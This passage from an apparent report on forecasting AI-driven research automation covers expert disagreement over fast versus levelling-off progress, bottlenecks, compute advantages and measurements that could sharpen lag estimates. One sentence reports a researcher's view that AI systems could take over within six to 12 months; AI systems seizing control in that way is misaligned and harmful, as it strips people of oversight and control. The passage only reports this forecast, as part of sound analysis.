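Experts disagree most about the figure for future growth that the formula requires. Toner and colleagues found that people with strong views at their July 2025 workshop tended to fall into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different processes in mind.

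On one view, AI takes over more and more of the research, raising productivity by perhaps 20% at first, then tenfold and eventually a thousandfold. Faster research also means that obstacles are overcome sooner. In a less dramatic version, AI does just as much of the work, but each improvement is too small to drive the next, so capabilities level off.

Other participants expected some kinds of work to resist automation. If AI can write code but can't devise research programmes, progress will be limited by how fast people can devise them. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up only some steps of a process has a limited benefit. Progress might also keep creating new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research might then go very fast with people still at the centre of it.

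New evidence may not settle the disagreement, because each side can explain away what the other considers important. In 2025, for example, models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a sudden improvement once they were fixed. If AI then automates many more tasks, the first person can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, and that the hard ones remain. Until progress reaches a bottleneck, it is hard to tell whether the bottleneck doesn't exist or just hasn't started to matter.

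METR's report on Anthropic, a partial test of this claim, moved some forecasts by years but did not produce agreement. The AI Futures Project brought its dates forward sharply in response. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. But Mowshowitz also found many sceptics, and two months earlier *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) had argued against expecting runaway self-improvement.

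Which side of this disagreement is right also matters for teams behind the frontier. Toner and colleagues expect that if research becomes highly automated, compute will largely determine how much each organisation can accelerate, which favours whoever has the most chips. The leaders may also keep their best models for themselves, so open-weight models might fall further behind the frontier. If progress levels off instead, small teams would have time to roughly match the leaders.

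### Measurements that would change a forecast

The most useful evidence would come from the randomised trial of expert and novice teams, with and without agents. The dates of 2028 and 2030 would apply to any team with enough money if novices with agents did nearly as well as experts, but only to teams that already had experts if the novices did much worse.

The next most useful measurement would be a better estimate of the leaders' growth, since raising g from 14 to 150 nearly halves the lag. Companies could publish how much compute they need each year to reach the same training loss. Toner and colleagues list this kind of measurement among the indicators that are both especially valuable and feasible to collect now. It would also help to know how much of any improvement a small team could copy, because a secret method speeds up only the company that has it.

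Labs could also disclose how far their internal models are ahead of the ones they sell. If a lab's best internal model is six months ahead of its public one, a team that appears to be seven months behind is really 13 months behind. Running FrontierML with much larger budgets could help too. Scores at $200 per task are a poor guide to how an agent would perform with $100,000, where a mistake about when to stop a run costs far more.

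The lag depends only weakly on the exact size of the leaders' training bills. At a growth rate of 14x per year, a twofold error in the team's share changes the lag by only about three months.
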